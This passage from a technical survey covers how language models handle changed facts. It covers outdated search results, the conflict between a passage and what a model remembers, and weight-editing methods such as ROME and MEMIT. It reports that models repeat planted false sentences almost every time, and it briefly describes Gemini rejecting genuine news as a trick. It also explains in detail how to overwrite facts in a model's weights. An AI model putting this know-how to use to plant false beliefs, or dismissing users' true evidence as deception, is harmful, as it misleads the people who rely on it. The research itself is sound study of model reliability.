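Outdated pages remain on the web, so a model that searches it must tell them from current ones. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested whether models do this, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. In one case, Enrique Lores had become chief executive of PayPal on March 1, 2026. In August the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss held the job. Luna ran one search limited to PayPal's own website, got 18 results, opened none of them and replied that the claim was accurate, citing an old article.

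Luna usually avoided such errors, answering 93.5% of the direct questions correctly with its own web search. But in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, it answered from the snippets in the result list without opening a page. The researchers then gave Luna and six open-model setups identical search results. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports facts, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%, respectively.

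The models might have opened more pages on easier questions, so the researchers also put the right page directly in the prompt. On 50 outdated claims about sports, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 when it had to find the page in the search results and none when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3 8B still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16. Gemma's errors therefore came mostly from not reading the page, which a developer can fix by having the software open the top results automatically. Qwen sometimes gave the old answer even after reading the current page.

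### Facts that change many times

Norvane has changed chief executives once, but some facts change repeatedly. Kim and colleagues' OAKS test covers such facts by repeating the same questions as a text unfolds. It has a synthetic part with 1,200 questions and a part based on 39 novels with 870 multiple-choice questions. People who knew the books checked the correct answer at every point in the story.

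Gemini 3 Pro got 66.3% on the synthetic part and 75.5% on the novels. The average over 14 models was 39.4% and 57.5%. Accuracy fell as the changes became more frequent:

| How often the answer changes | Synthetic texts | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 42.2% | 65.4% |
| Moderately | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Frequently | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Kim and colleagues also tracked how the models' answers changed from one piece of text to the next. When the correct answer had just changed, models switched to the right new answer 38% of the time and kept their previous answer, now wrong, 21% of the time. They also updated too readily, switching to a wrong answer 32% of the time when the correct answer had stayed the same. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering raised its accuracy on the synthetic part from 43.2% to 56.2% and halved the share of changes it missed by keeping a wrong answer.

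Retrieval can lower scores on such questions. With the 30 most relevant pieces instead of the whole text, Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 66.3% to 51.3% on the synthetic part, though Gemini 2.5 Pro gained two points. If retrieval misses the latest change, or any change that a count depends on, the remaining pieces lead to a wrong answer. For example, to work out how many seats on Norvane's board are vacant after a year of appointments and resignations, the reader needs all of them. It is safer to index a single page with the current membership, and replace it after each change, than to rely on the reader to add up a year of announcements.

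### A software library after a year of changes

A collection can change without becoming outdated. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow about LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, and checked whether a collection of ten code repositories still supported the answers a year later. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628 as its developers moved and withdrew material.

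The 2025 collection still supported 202 of the 203 questions. The researchers had broken the original answers into 640 key facts, and an AI model found at least one supporting document for 639 of them. Much of the information had moved between repositories. LangChain's repository held 51% of the supporting documents in 2024 and 25% in 2025, while the share held by LlamaIndex, a competing library, grew from 16% to 23%. One class for loading web pages was in LangChain's code in 2024 and in LlamaIndex's in 2025. The better embedding models retrieved documents about as well as before. One Qwen3 model found 43.6% of the supporting documents in its top 50 results in 2024 and 43.7% in 2025.

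An index of LangChain's repository alone would have lost more, so a broad collection gives some protection when one source deletes or reorganizes its pages. But it also keeps obsolete explanations that their source has removed. Because the key facts came from the original answers, the study shows that the collection still contains the old information, but not that the old advice still works. Old advice often stops working, as in the failures with changed Python functions that Ashik and colleagues reported.

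### When a passage contradicts the weights

Even if the index contains only the press release about Lee, the reader's weights still favor "Ito". Researchers first studied this conflict between passage and memory by altering passages. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a different one, a technique called entity substitution, and checked whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. Across seven models, the answer came from memory about 47% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). Xie and colleagues later wrote fluent passages supporting the new answer instead of swapping a single name, and models followed those passages about 96% of the time.

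Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the passages. If someone replaces "Ito" with "Lee" in an article about Ito's career, the birthplace and earlier jobs still belong to Ito, and a model can detect the mismatch. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the two experiments also used different models. *ClashEval* (2024), by Wu, Wu and Zou, introduced errors of varying size into passages. GPT-4o and other leading models of that year often replaced a correct answer with the wrong one in the passage, though less often when the altered value was far from the true one.

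Recent models follow the supplied text even more often. Jeripity Venkata placed a single false sentence before each of 450 questions about facts such as the director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the added sentence, the models in the study answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to override. But on the third of the questions with the best-known subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 still repeated the false answer 98.7% of the time. This helps in Norvane's case, since a current model that receives only the press release will almost certainly answer "Lee".

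Models are less likely to adopt a false sentence if they have already answered the question. When the false sentence came after the model's own answer in the conversation, Claude adopted the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. On the best-known subjects, both rates fell to about 71%. A chat assistant that first answers "Ito" from memory and searches only when the user objects is therefore more likely to stay with "Ito" than one that searches first.

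Conflicts are also harder to handle when they are partial. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced some or all of the real names in documents with invented ones and asked questions that required reasoning over the text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models, accuracy fell as the share of invented names rose toward half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. When half the names are still real, the model remembers facts about them, and some of those conflict with the text, which can't happen when every name is invented.

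Walters and colleagues studied where in a model's processing the old answer becomes more likely than the new one. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate the most likely next word after each one. They asked three open models about footballers who had changed clubs. Each prompt included a list of facts naming the old club, followed by the player's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3 8B answered wrongly, the new club was more likely than the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old club was more likely in the last few. In Gemma 4 31B the old club was more likely throughout. Because the prompt also named the old club, the experiment mixes conflict between passages with conflict between the passages and the model's memory.

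Such findings suggest adjusting the parts of a model that favor memory, but this is difficult. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier experiments on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads promote the passage's answer and others the remembered one, but a head can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so weakening one doesn't reliably make the model answer from the passage.

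### Passages dated after the cutoff

A model can also reject a correct passage because it doesn't accept the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, the model's pretraining text ended in 2024, and it insisted it was still 2024. It treated news articles and screenshots of Google searches as attempts to trick it. dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accepted the date once it had internet access.

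This is one conversation, and the effect seems milder in ordinary use. The blogger jefftk, in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published some of the reasoning that Gemini produces when asked about current news. The reasoning includes the possibilities that Gemini's clock is wrong or that the user wants a forecast written as news. Gemini nearly always gives a reasonable answer, but only after spending a lot of time and text on these possibilities.

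A model can have a training cutoff without this doubt. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models with 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. The team then took the version of Gemini 3 Flash from before fine-tuning and trained it on the same 10,000 prompts with different sets of example responses. The model showed the date confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when they came from the training data of Olmo, an open model. The confusion therefore came mostly from the example responses rather than the pretraining text.

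Deleting the training prompts that mention dates had almost no effect on the model's confusion about dates, because it picked up the habit from the remaining Gemini responses. Replacing only the responses to those prompts with Olmo's prevented the confusion, even though the prompts made up a small part of the training set. A company that builds an open-book system on such a model can't change its training, but it can check before launch whether the model accepts a press release dated after its cutoff.

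### Following true passages and false ones

When a passage disagrees with what the model remembers, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the memory is outdated or the passage is false. A model that follows passages more faithfully will therefore also follow more false ones.

Let a be the share of contradicting passages that the reader follows, and q the share of those passages that are right. Suppose that either the passage or the memory is always right. Then

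accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

| Kind of fact | q | Accuracy if a = 0.98 | Accuracy if a = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes often, such as a chief executive | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Settled, such as the year a war ended | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The formula also equals (1 − q) + a × (2q − 1), so following more passages helps when more than half of the contradicting ones are right and hurts when fewer than half are. No single value of a is best for both rows. The ideal reader would follow passages about facts that change and reject passages that contradict settled facts.

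*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages persuade models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted a model's resistance to the passage better than the popularity of the fact's subject did. Jeripity Venkata found that only popularity mattered, but used questions about stable facts, which can't show the effect of change.

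Instructions can greatly change how often a model follows the passage it is given. When Jeripity Venkata told models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it 6% to 12% of the time, and two open models followed it 51% and 71% of the time. The second instruction protects against a false passage about Norvane, but it also makes the model reject the press release, so it is useful only where the weights are likely to be right.

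A model answering from retrieved passages has to judge them on something other than whether they agree with its memory. Hu and colleagues measured how well current models do this when some of the pages are false. GPT-5.4-mini scored 55.6% with outdated and off-target pages. Adding false pages reduced its score to 43.1%, and also hiding the web addresses reduced it to 34.0%. The model evidently relied more on the address than on whether the pages supported one another to decide what to trust.

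Asking a model to judge each page's relevance and reliability before the answering step raised GPT-5.4-mini from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8 27B from 43.1% to 59.0%. It lowered GLM-4.7-Flash from 34.8% to 19.8%, so the step helps only if the judging model is good enough. Even with this step, GPT-5.4-mini stayed below the 70.8% it reached with only the correct pages. An organization that controls its index can do much of this work beforehand by deciding who may add pages.

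## Editing the weights: how it works and how well it holds

Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model answers "Lee" without a passage, which avoids the conflict between passage and memory. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Norvane, chief executive, Ito). An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) write this as (s, r, o → o*) in *MQUAKE*, so the Norvane edit is (Norvane, chief executive, Ito → Lee).

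### ROME: one fact, one matrix

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and many later editors build on it. ROME treats one part of the model as a lookup table. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time and ends in a large matrix W. The input to W is a list of numbers called the key, k, and the output Wk is the value. ROME assumes that the key identifies the subject and that the value passes facts about it to later layers. It works in four steps:

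1. Locate the layer. The researchers run the model on a prompt such as "The chief executive of Norvane is", then run it again after adding noise to the subject's name, which spoils the answer. They restore internal states from the first run one at a time and record which ones bring the answer back. This procedure, causal tracing, points to the feed-forward networks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.
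2. Read the key. The program runs the model on the prompt and records the input to W at the last token of "Norvane". This is k*.
3. Compute the value. The program searches in small steps for an output v* that makes the model continue with "Lee" when v* takes the place of the original output. The weights stay fixed during the search.
4. Apply the update. The program adds a matrix Δ to W such that (W + Δ)k* = v*.

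Many matrices meet the condition in step 4. ROME uses the one that disturbs the outputs for ordinary text least:

Δ = (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C records how strongly the keys of ordinary text use each direction, and the program computes it once from a large text collection. The first bracket is a column of numbers giving the change that the output needs. The rest of the formula is a row of numbers that sets how much of this change each key receives. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name. In GPT-J, the six-billion-weight model used in many early editing experiments, W has 4,096 by 16,384 entries. An edit can change all 67 million of them, but the 20,480 numbers in the column and row describe it completely.

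The same formula gives the share of the change that reaches any other key k:

share = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

Suppose keys have only two numbers and Norvane's key, k*, is (1, 2). Suppose also that C is diagonal, with 4 for the first direction and 1 for the second, because ordinary text uses the first much more. Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 2).

| Prompt | Key | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "The chief executive of Norvane is" | (1, 2) | 1.00 |
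| "Who runs Norvane?" | (1.1, 1.9) | 0.96 |
| A question about another company | (1, 0.2) | 0.15 |

The edit carries over to the reworded question because that question's key is almost the same as the original's. It has little effect on the other company, whose key is different. Without C, the other company's share would be 0.28. In a real model, how well the edit works depends on whether the keys are as well separated as they are here.

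Researchers disagree about whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. Meng and colleagues found that edits work best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as causal tracing suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where an edit works best. Their method, ROME, uses a preset layer, layer 6 in GPT-J, instead of searching for each fact's layer.

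### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: many facts at once

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads each edit over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, so that no single matrix has to change much. It also solves for all the edits together. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for one layer as

Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K holds the keys of all the edited subjects side by side and M holds the values that they should produce. ROME hits its target value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a small miss in return for disturbing other keys less. With a single edit, the subject's key receives q/(1 + q) of the change, where q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. In the two-number example q is 4.25, so Norvane's key gets 81% of the change.

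MEMIT handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), writing 10,000 edits into GPT-J takes about nine hours, or roughly three seconds per fact.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects existing knowledge more strictly. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains that it projects the update into the null space of the knowledge to be preserved, meaning the directions that the keys of that knowledge don't use. A key with no component in those directions produces exactly the same output as before. If Norvane's edit could use only the second direction in the example, the other company's share would drop from 0.15 to 0.10. However, the more facts a developer wants to protect, the fewer directions remain for edits.

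### Four tests of an edit

Researchers check an edit in four ways:

- Reliability: the model gives the new answer to the prompt that the edit used. Example: it completes "The chief executive of Norvane is" with "Lee".
- Generalization: the model gives the new answer to rewordings. Example: it answers "Lee" to "Who runs Norvane?"
- Locality: answers about unrelated facts stay the same. Example: it still names the right chief executive for every other company.
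- Portability: the model can reason with the new fact. Example: it can work out which university Norvane's chief executive attended.

By the usual measurements of the first three, editing looked close to solved. Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *K-Edit*, list results for GPT-J on invented changes of fact:

| Method | Edits made together | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
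| Fine-tuning | 1 | 100.0% | 73.8% | 43.4% |
| ROME | 1 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| MEMIT | 1 | 99.8% | 95.2% | 81.7% |
| ROME | 1,000 | 68.2% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 99.7% | 93.4% | 80.6% |

Plain fine-tuning teaches the new sentence but changes more than half of the neighboring facts. MEMIT performs almost as well after a thousand edits as after one. These tests are lenient because they count an edit as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the model can still write something else.

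### Ordinary questions instead of editing tests

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits the way researchers test any question-answering system. They collected 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and kept those a model answered wrongly. In one experiment, they made a single edit for each question, always starting from the original model. In another, they made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

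| Method | What it changes | Correct after one edit | Correct after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tunes one layer on the new answer | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | Computes a change to one layer | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | Computes a change to several layers | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | Uses a helper network to turn the training signal into a weight change | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
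| WISE | Trains an added memory module | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | Adds a lookup table of replacement internal states | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

The average after one edit is 38.5%, compared with about 96% on the usual editing tests. To find out why, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of the questions, replacing one lenient condition at a time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

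| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| The prompt also contains a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the answer as right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The model's own output determines where the answer ends | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

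The usual test feeds the model the correct answer token by token while it is answering, a technique called teacher forcing. Suppose Lee's full name is Anna Maria Lee and the edited model would begin its answer with "Ito". The test counts that token as wrong, then supplies "Anna" in its place. The model can easily continue with "Maria" and "Lee", so it scores two out of three, although a user would have read "Ito". Teacher forcing makes sense in training, but in real use there is no correct answer to feed in.

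It also hides what comes after the answer, because the test stops once the model has written as many tokens as the reference contains. When edited models had to stop by themselves, they often kept going. One gave the first physics Nobel laureate's name three times in a row, and another wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. These two conditions, which both depend on knowing the reference answer, account for about 70% of ROME's fall from 98.5% to 55.6%.

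The 38.5% average somewhat understates how well the better methods work. With Llama 3 8B, single edits with ROME produced the right answer to 69.1% of the new questions and 82.0% of those in ZsRE, an older editing test. Yang and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion weights, and they didn't compare the weight edits with putting the fact in the prompt. But the prompt would be hard to beat, since Jeripity Venkata found that leading models nearly always adopt a claim given there, even a false one.

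### A thousand edits in a row

Real changes arrive one after another, so the columns for 1,000 edits matter more for keeping a model current. Averaged over three models and all six methods, the models answered 9.3% of the edited questions correctly. Without FT-M, the figure is about 3%. FT-M kept 40.5% of its edits on average, but the models lost most of their earlier knowledge. In Llama 3 8B, it preserved 0.4% of the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all of them because its lookup table sits outside the original weights, but it hardly ever gave the new answer.

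*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to GPT-J and a smaller model. Performance declined slowly and then collapsed. The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the distance between the edited layers and the original ones. MEMIT lasted considerably longer than ROME, partly because a single bad edit was less likely to wreck the model.

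MEMIT's formula suggests one cause. C summarizes ordinary text, so it steers each update away from the directions that text uses, but it contains nothing about the keys of earlier edits. If MEMIT writes the edit for Norvane today and an edit for another company tomorrow, nothing in the second calculation protects "Lee". Yang and colleagues saw this happen in Llama 3 8B with five batches of 20 edits. The first batch worked well initially but lost accuracy with each later batch, and the later batches were less accurate even when first written.

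If MEMIT writes all the edits in one batch, K contains all their keys, and the calculation accounts for every one. MEMIT worked best that way and much worse with smaller batches. A company could therefore keep a list of its changes and, whenever the list grows, return to the original model and write the whole list again. At three seconds per edit, 1,000 edits would take just under an hour on GPT-J. But when Yang and colleagues varied the batch size with Llama 3 8B, no combination of method and batch size reached 30% on 1,000 edits.

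### Facts that should change with the edit

If Lee replaces Ito, the answer to "Who is married to the chief executive of Norvane?" changes too. Zhong and colleagues built a test, MQuAKE, from such questions. They took chains of two to four linked facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept only chains in which GPT-J knew every fact. They then replaced one or more facts with invented ones. One pair of edits makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E and moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, so the answer changes from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing. A smaller set uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. Each question is worded three ways, and the model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly.

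| GPT-J | Recalls the edited fact, invented changes | Answers the linked question, invented changes | Recalls the edited fact, real changes | Answers the linked question, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing, scored on the old answers | | 40.5% | | 34.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 99.0% | 16.0% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 0.3% |
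| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 100.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-J learned every real change through ROME and MEMIT but could use almost none of them. Asking it to reason step by step raised ROME's score to 19.9% on the invented changes and MEND's to 38.2% on the real ones, compared with 39.5% and 46.8% for the unedited model with the same prompt. The gain makes sense because a model that first writes "Lee" can then look up Lee in the ordinary way. Without that step, the model has to get from Norvane to Lee and on to Lee's spouse inside its layers. ROME chooses v* so that "Lee" comes out as the next word, which doesn't ensure that the later layers can use Lee as the subject of another lookup.

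Markowitz and colleagues tried to repair this by writing the linked facts as well. After the edit that makes Rishi Sunak prime minister, their method adds a second edit with the prompt "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" and the answer Akshata Murty, taken from a database. This raised GPT-J's accuracy on MQuAKE from 8.1% with MEMIT alone to 14.5%. The unedited model scores 43.4% on the old answers. When they left out the link that a question tested, accuracy was still 11.5%, so about half of the gain didn't come from simply memorizing the extra facts.

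A fact stated in reverse needs its own edit. The MEMIT paper notes that the method has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately. An edit that makes Lee the answer to "Who runs Norvane?" therefore may not help with "Which company does Lee run?"

RippleEdits, the test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), covers more kinds of consequence, checking both the related facts that should change and the ones that should not. Weight editors often failed to make the related facts consistent. The best results came from a simple baseline that leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This amounts to an open-book system whose retriever always finds the right fact. *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical generalization, where the model has to combine the edited fact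 with rules of inference, as the hardest part of the test.

### Editors that keep the facts in a memory

Several methods that researchers classify as editors also leave the model's weights unchanged. They store the edits separately and look them up when a question arrives.

SERAC trains a classifier to check whether a question concerns a stored edit. If it does, a small additional model answers using the edit. Otherwise, the original model answers as before.

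IKE puts the new fact in the prompt together with worked examples that it selects by similarity. Some examples restate a new fact, some reword the question, and some show a neighboring fact that should not change. The last kind are meant to keep the model from naming Lee as the head of other companies.

Zhong and colleagues propose MeLLo alongside their test to handle linked questions. For "Who is married to the chief executive of Norvane?", the model writes the subquestion "Who is the chief executive of Norvane?" and a tentative answer, "Ito". A retriever finds the closest stored edit, "The chief executive of Norvane is Lee". The model judges that this contradicts its tentative answer, replaces "Ito" with "Lee", and moves on to "Who is married to Lee?" The table gives accuracy on MQuAKE when the memory holds the edits for one question and when it holds the edits for all of them.

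| Method | Invented changes, one question | Invented changes, 3,000 questions | Real changes, one question | Real changes, 1,868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with MEMIT | 11.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-J with MEND | 11.7% | 6.1% | 38.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-J with MeLLo | 38.9% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with MeLLo | 52.1% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

These methods are effectively retrieval systems. Their memory is an index of single sentences, and it has the usual weaknesses of retrieval. MeLLo's accuracy falls as the memory grows, because more stored edits compete with the right one. With the same retriever, GPT-3.5's performance dropped much less than GPT-J's on the real changes, so part of GPT-J's drop comes from the reader, which has to recognize when a retrieved sentence is irrelevant.

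In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that retrieval-augmented generation should not be equated with knowledge editing, because it supplements what a model knows, whereas an editor has to overwrite one fact and leave its neighbors alone. They used a retriever trained for ordinary question answering to build prompts for edits in Qwen2.5 7B. The model adopted 83.0% of the edits but kept its original answers to only 8.0% of questions about neighboring facts. Their own method, which learns to balance IKE's three kinds of example, reached 96.0% and 60.0%, respectively.

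This is a weakness of prompts that contain an edit, but it matters less for an ordinary open-book system, because the test keeps the edit in the prompt while asking about a neighboring fact. Given a question about another company, a retriever would normally fetch pages about that company instead of Norvane's press release. The weakness persists in newer models. With standard IKE, Qwen3 4B adopted 98.7% of the edits but kept 46.3% of the neighboring facts.

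### Editing from a page of text

Editing a model with triples requires someone to first extract them from running text, such as a press release that contains several facts. Researchers have therefore tried training a model directly on the text, which is in effect continued pretraining on a single document. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, then asked the models about individual facts. The later a fact came in the text, the worse the models recalled it. Word overlap between their answers and the correct ones fell by up to 56% from the first facts to the last.

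The researchers call the cause context reliance. During training, the model predicts each fact with all the preceding sentences in its context and learns to tie the fact to them. A user's question doesn't include those sentences. When the researchers put the original opening, which didn't contain the answer, back in front of the question, the probability of the correct answer almost recovered.

They also proved that a single training step produces this effect in a simplified transformer. For example, suppose the model scores "Ito" at 1.5 whenever it reads Norvane's name. The press release puts a sentence about the company's annual meeting before the news about Lee. One training step on the release adds 1 to the score of "Lee" when the prompt contains the name and another 1 when it contains that sentence. The model then answers "Lee", with a score of 2, if the prompt contains both, but still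 answers "Ito" if asked only about Norvane, because "Lee" scores just 1.

Splitting the text into single sentences did not solve the problem, since the model could no longer tell what "he" or "it" referred to. Training on paraphrases made recall worse everywhere. Zhou and colleagues' method, COIN, adds a penalty whenever the model's prediction from the full text differs from the one it makes from only the last few words. This reduced the drop between the first and last facts from 41.8% to 22.9%.

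Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, offer another explanation. Even before a model is trained on a passage, the later sentences are easier to predict because the earlier ones provide clues. The training loss on the later sentences therefore starts low, and the model learns little from them. Shuffling the sentences gave the same pattern, which rules out that the later facts were easier. Their method, FOVEATED, randomly shifts the position numbers of the preceding sentences during training, which makes those clues less reliable.

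In their tests, models that could recite a passage often failed to answer questions about it. After LoRA training on one set of passages, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the passage perfectly when given the original prompt, but gave the complete key phrase for only 43.8% of questions about single facts. With FOVEATED the figure was 56.8%, and the highest in any of their settings was 77.2%. One edited model gave 1919 instead of 1903 as the year a sports club was founded, and another gave 35 instead of 25 as the age at which a politician was elected to the local council. Each test involved only one passage, so these figures don't show what happens when a company adds a new document every day.

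The best recent result for changing the weights comes from Zhou and colleagues, who also ran Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE's linked questions:

| Method | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.3 | 38.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| MEMIT | 27.1 | 42.0 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 36.0 | 48.1 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| ROME | 42.4 | 46.5 | 34.4 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.3 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 71.7 |
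| COIN | 80.0 | 77.0 | 67.8 | 75.9 |

So a model can learn to reason with a new fact from its weights alone, which the 2023 results had made doubtful. After a batch of 256 edits with COIN, the model also kept its scores on GLUE, a set of general language tests. But most of the gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning, not precise editing. Fine-tuning beats ROME by almost 30 points, and COIN adds about four more. Zhou and colleagues credit the gain to training on complete statements instead of only the new object. Fine-tuning also kept the most edits in Yang and colleagues' sequence of 1,000, but it destroyed most of the unrelated knowledge. A batch of 256 is too small to show whether COIN avoids this damage.

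### What an edited model can do without an index

An edited model needs no index, retriever or passages in its prompt, and it can run on a laptop or phone without a network connection. An in-context editor, by contrast, always needs a lookup. When Wang and colleagues timed one on a model with three billion weights, selecting the examples for the prompt took 812 of the 924 milliseconds per answer.

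An edit also works when the model fails to search. Mistral Small, which skipped the search on most news questions, could have answered some of them if its weights had held the new facts. Answering from edited weights also avoids the risk of retrieving an outdated page.

Zhang and colleagues add that a change to the weights is more permanent. Someone who downloads a model can delete a separate memory of corrections, but can't do the same with a correction in the weights. This matters most to developers who release open models and want to remove a private address or a harmful instruction. It matters less to a company that runs its own system and expects someone to replace Lee. However, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one pattern of a ROME update can reveal which layer someone edited, and that the edited matrix can reveal which relation they changed.

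## Retrieval, editing and fine-tuning tested on the same changing facts

Most tests of model editing compare one editor with another, but a developer choosing between an index update and a weight change needs results for both on the same facts and questions. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 provide them. Retrieval handled new facts best in three and hardly helped in the fourth, largely because the researchers indexed very different material.

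### Half a million changes in Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a test called WikiBigEdit in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024, kept the facts that were new or changed, and used a language model to turn them into 506,035 question-answer pairs. The pairs are divided into eight successive steps of 27,000 to 122,000. Each step also has reworded questions, questions in the voice of a character such as a pirate, questions that combine two changed facts, and questions about similar facts that the update should not affect.

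Some changes in Wikidata add or correct old facts rather than reflect new events. One question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, the medieval Persian scholar, because someone entered or corrected that fact in 2024. The test therefore mixes recent facts with old, obscure ones that models never learned.

The researchers updated five models, each with seven or eight billion weights. They used three weight editors, ROME, MEMIT and WISE, and two versions of LoRA. Both LoRA versions trained for ten passes over each step's question-answer pairs, and one also merged the weights after every step. For retrieval, the researchers left the models' weights unchanged and stored the question-answer pairs. The retriever compared each new question with the stored questions and put the two closest pairs in the prompt. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models and all eight steps. It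 omits the editors, which failed long before the end of the first step.

| Method | Updated facts | Reworded questions | Two facts combined | Facts to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4% | 43.3% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| LoRA | 52.8% | 47.2% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3% | 58.3% | 47.4% | 55.7% |
| Retrieval | 97.1% | 84.3% | 48.6% | 54.1% |

The scores before any update look too high, since the researchers also report that 82% of the questions were unsolved. The accuracy measure probably gives credit for partly correct answers, as the usual editing tests do, so the differences between rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

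On Llama 2 7B, accuracy with ROME and MEMIT fell to almost zero within about 250 updates. WISE matched retrieval for fewer than 500 updates, then declined, and after 10,000 the model was no more accurate than before editing. MEMIT's developers had successfully made 10,000 edits, but in a single batch. When Thede and colleagues tried that, the model didn't collapse, but it answered fewer questions correctly than the unedited model. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch worked and later ones ruined the model. Saving up changes and writing them together therefore doesn't help at this scale.

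LoRA did well for about the first 100,000 updates and then slid back to the starting level or below it. Mistral 7B, one of the five models, dropped to 29.2% on the updated facts, which pulls down the average in the table. Merging made the training much more stable. After each step the researchers computed

new weights = 0.75 × weights before the step + 0.25 × weights after the step

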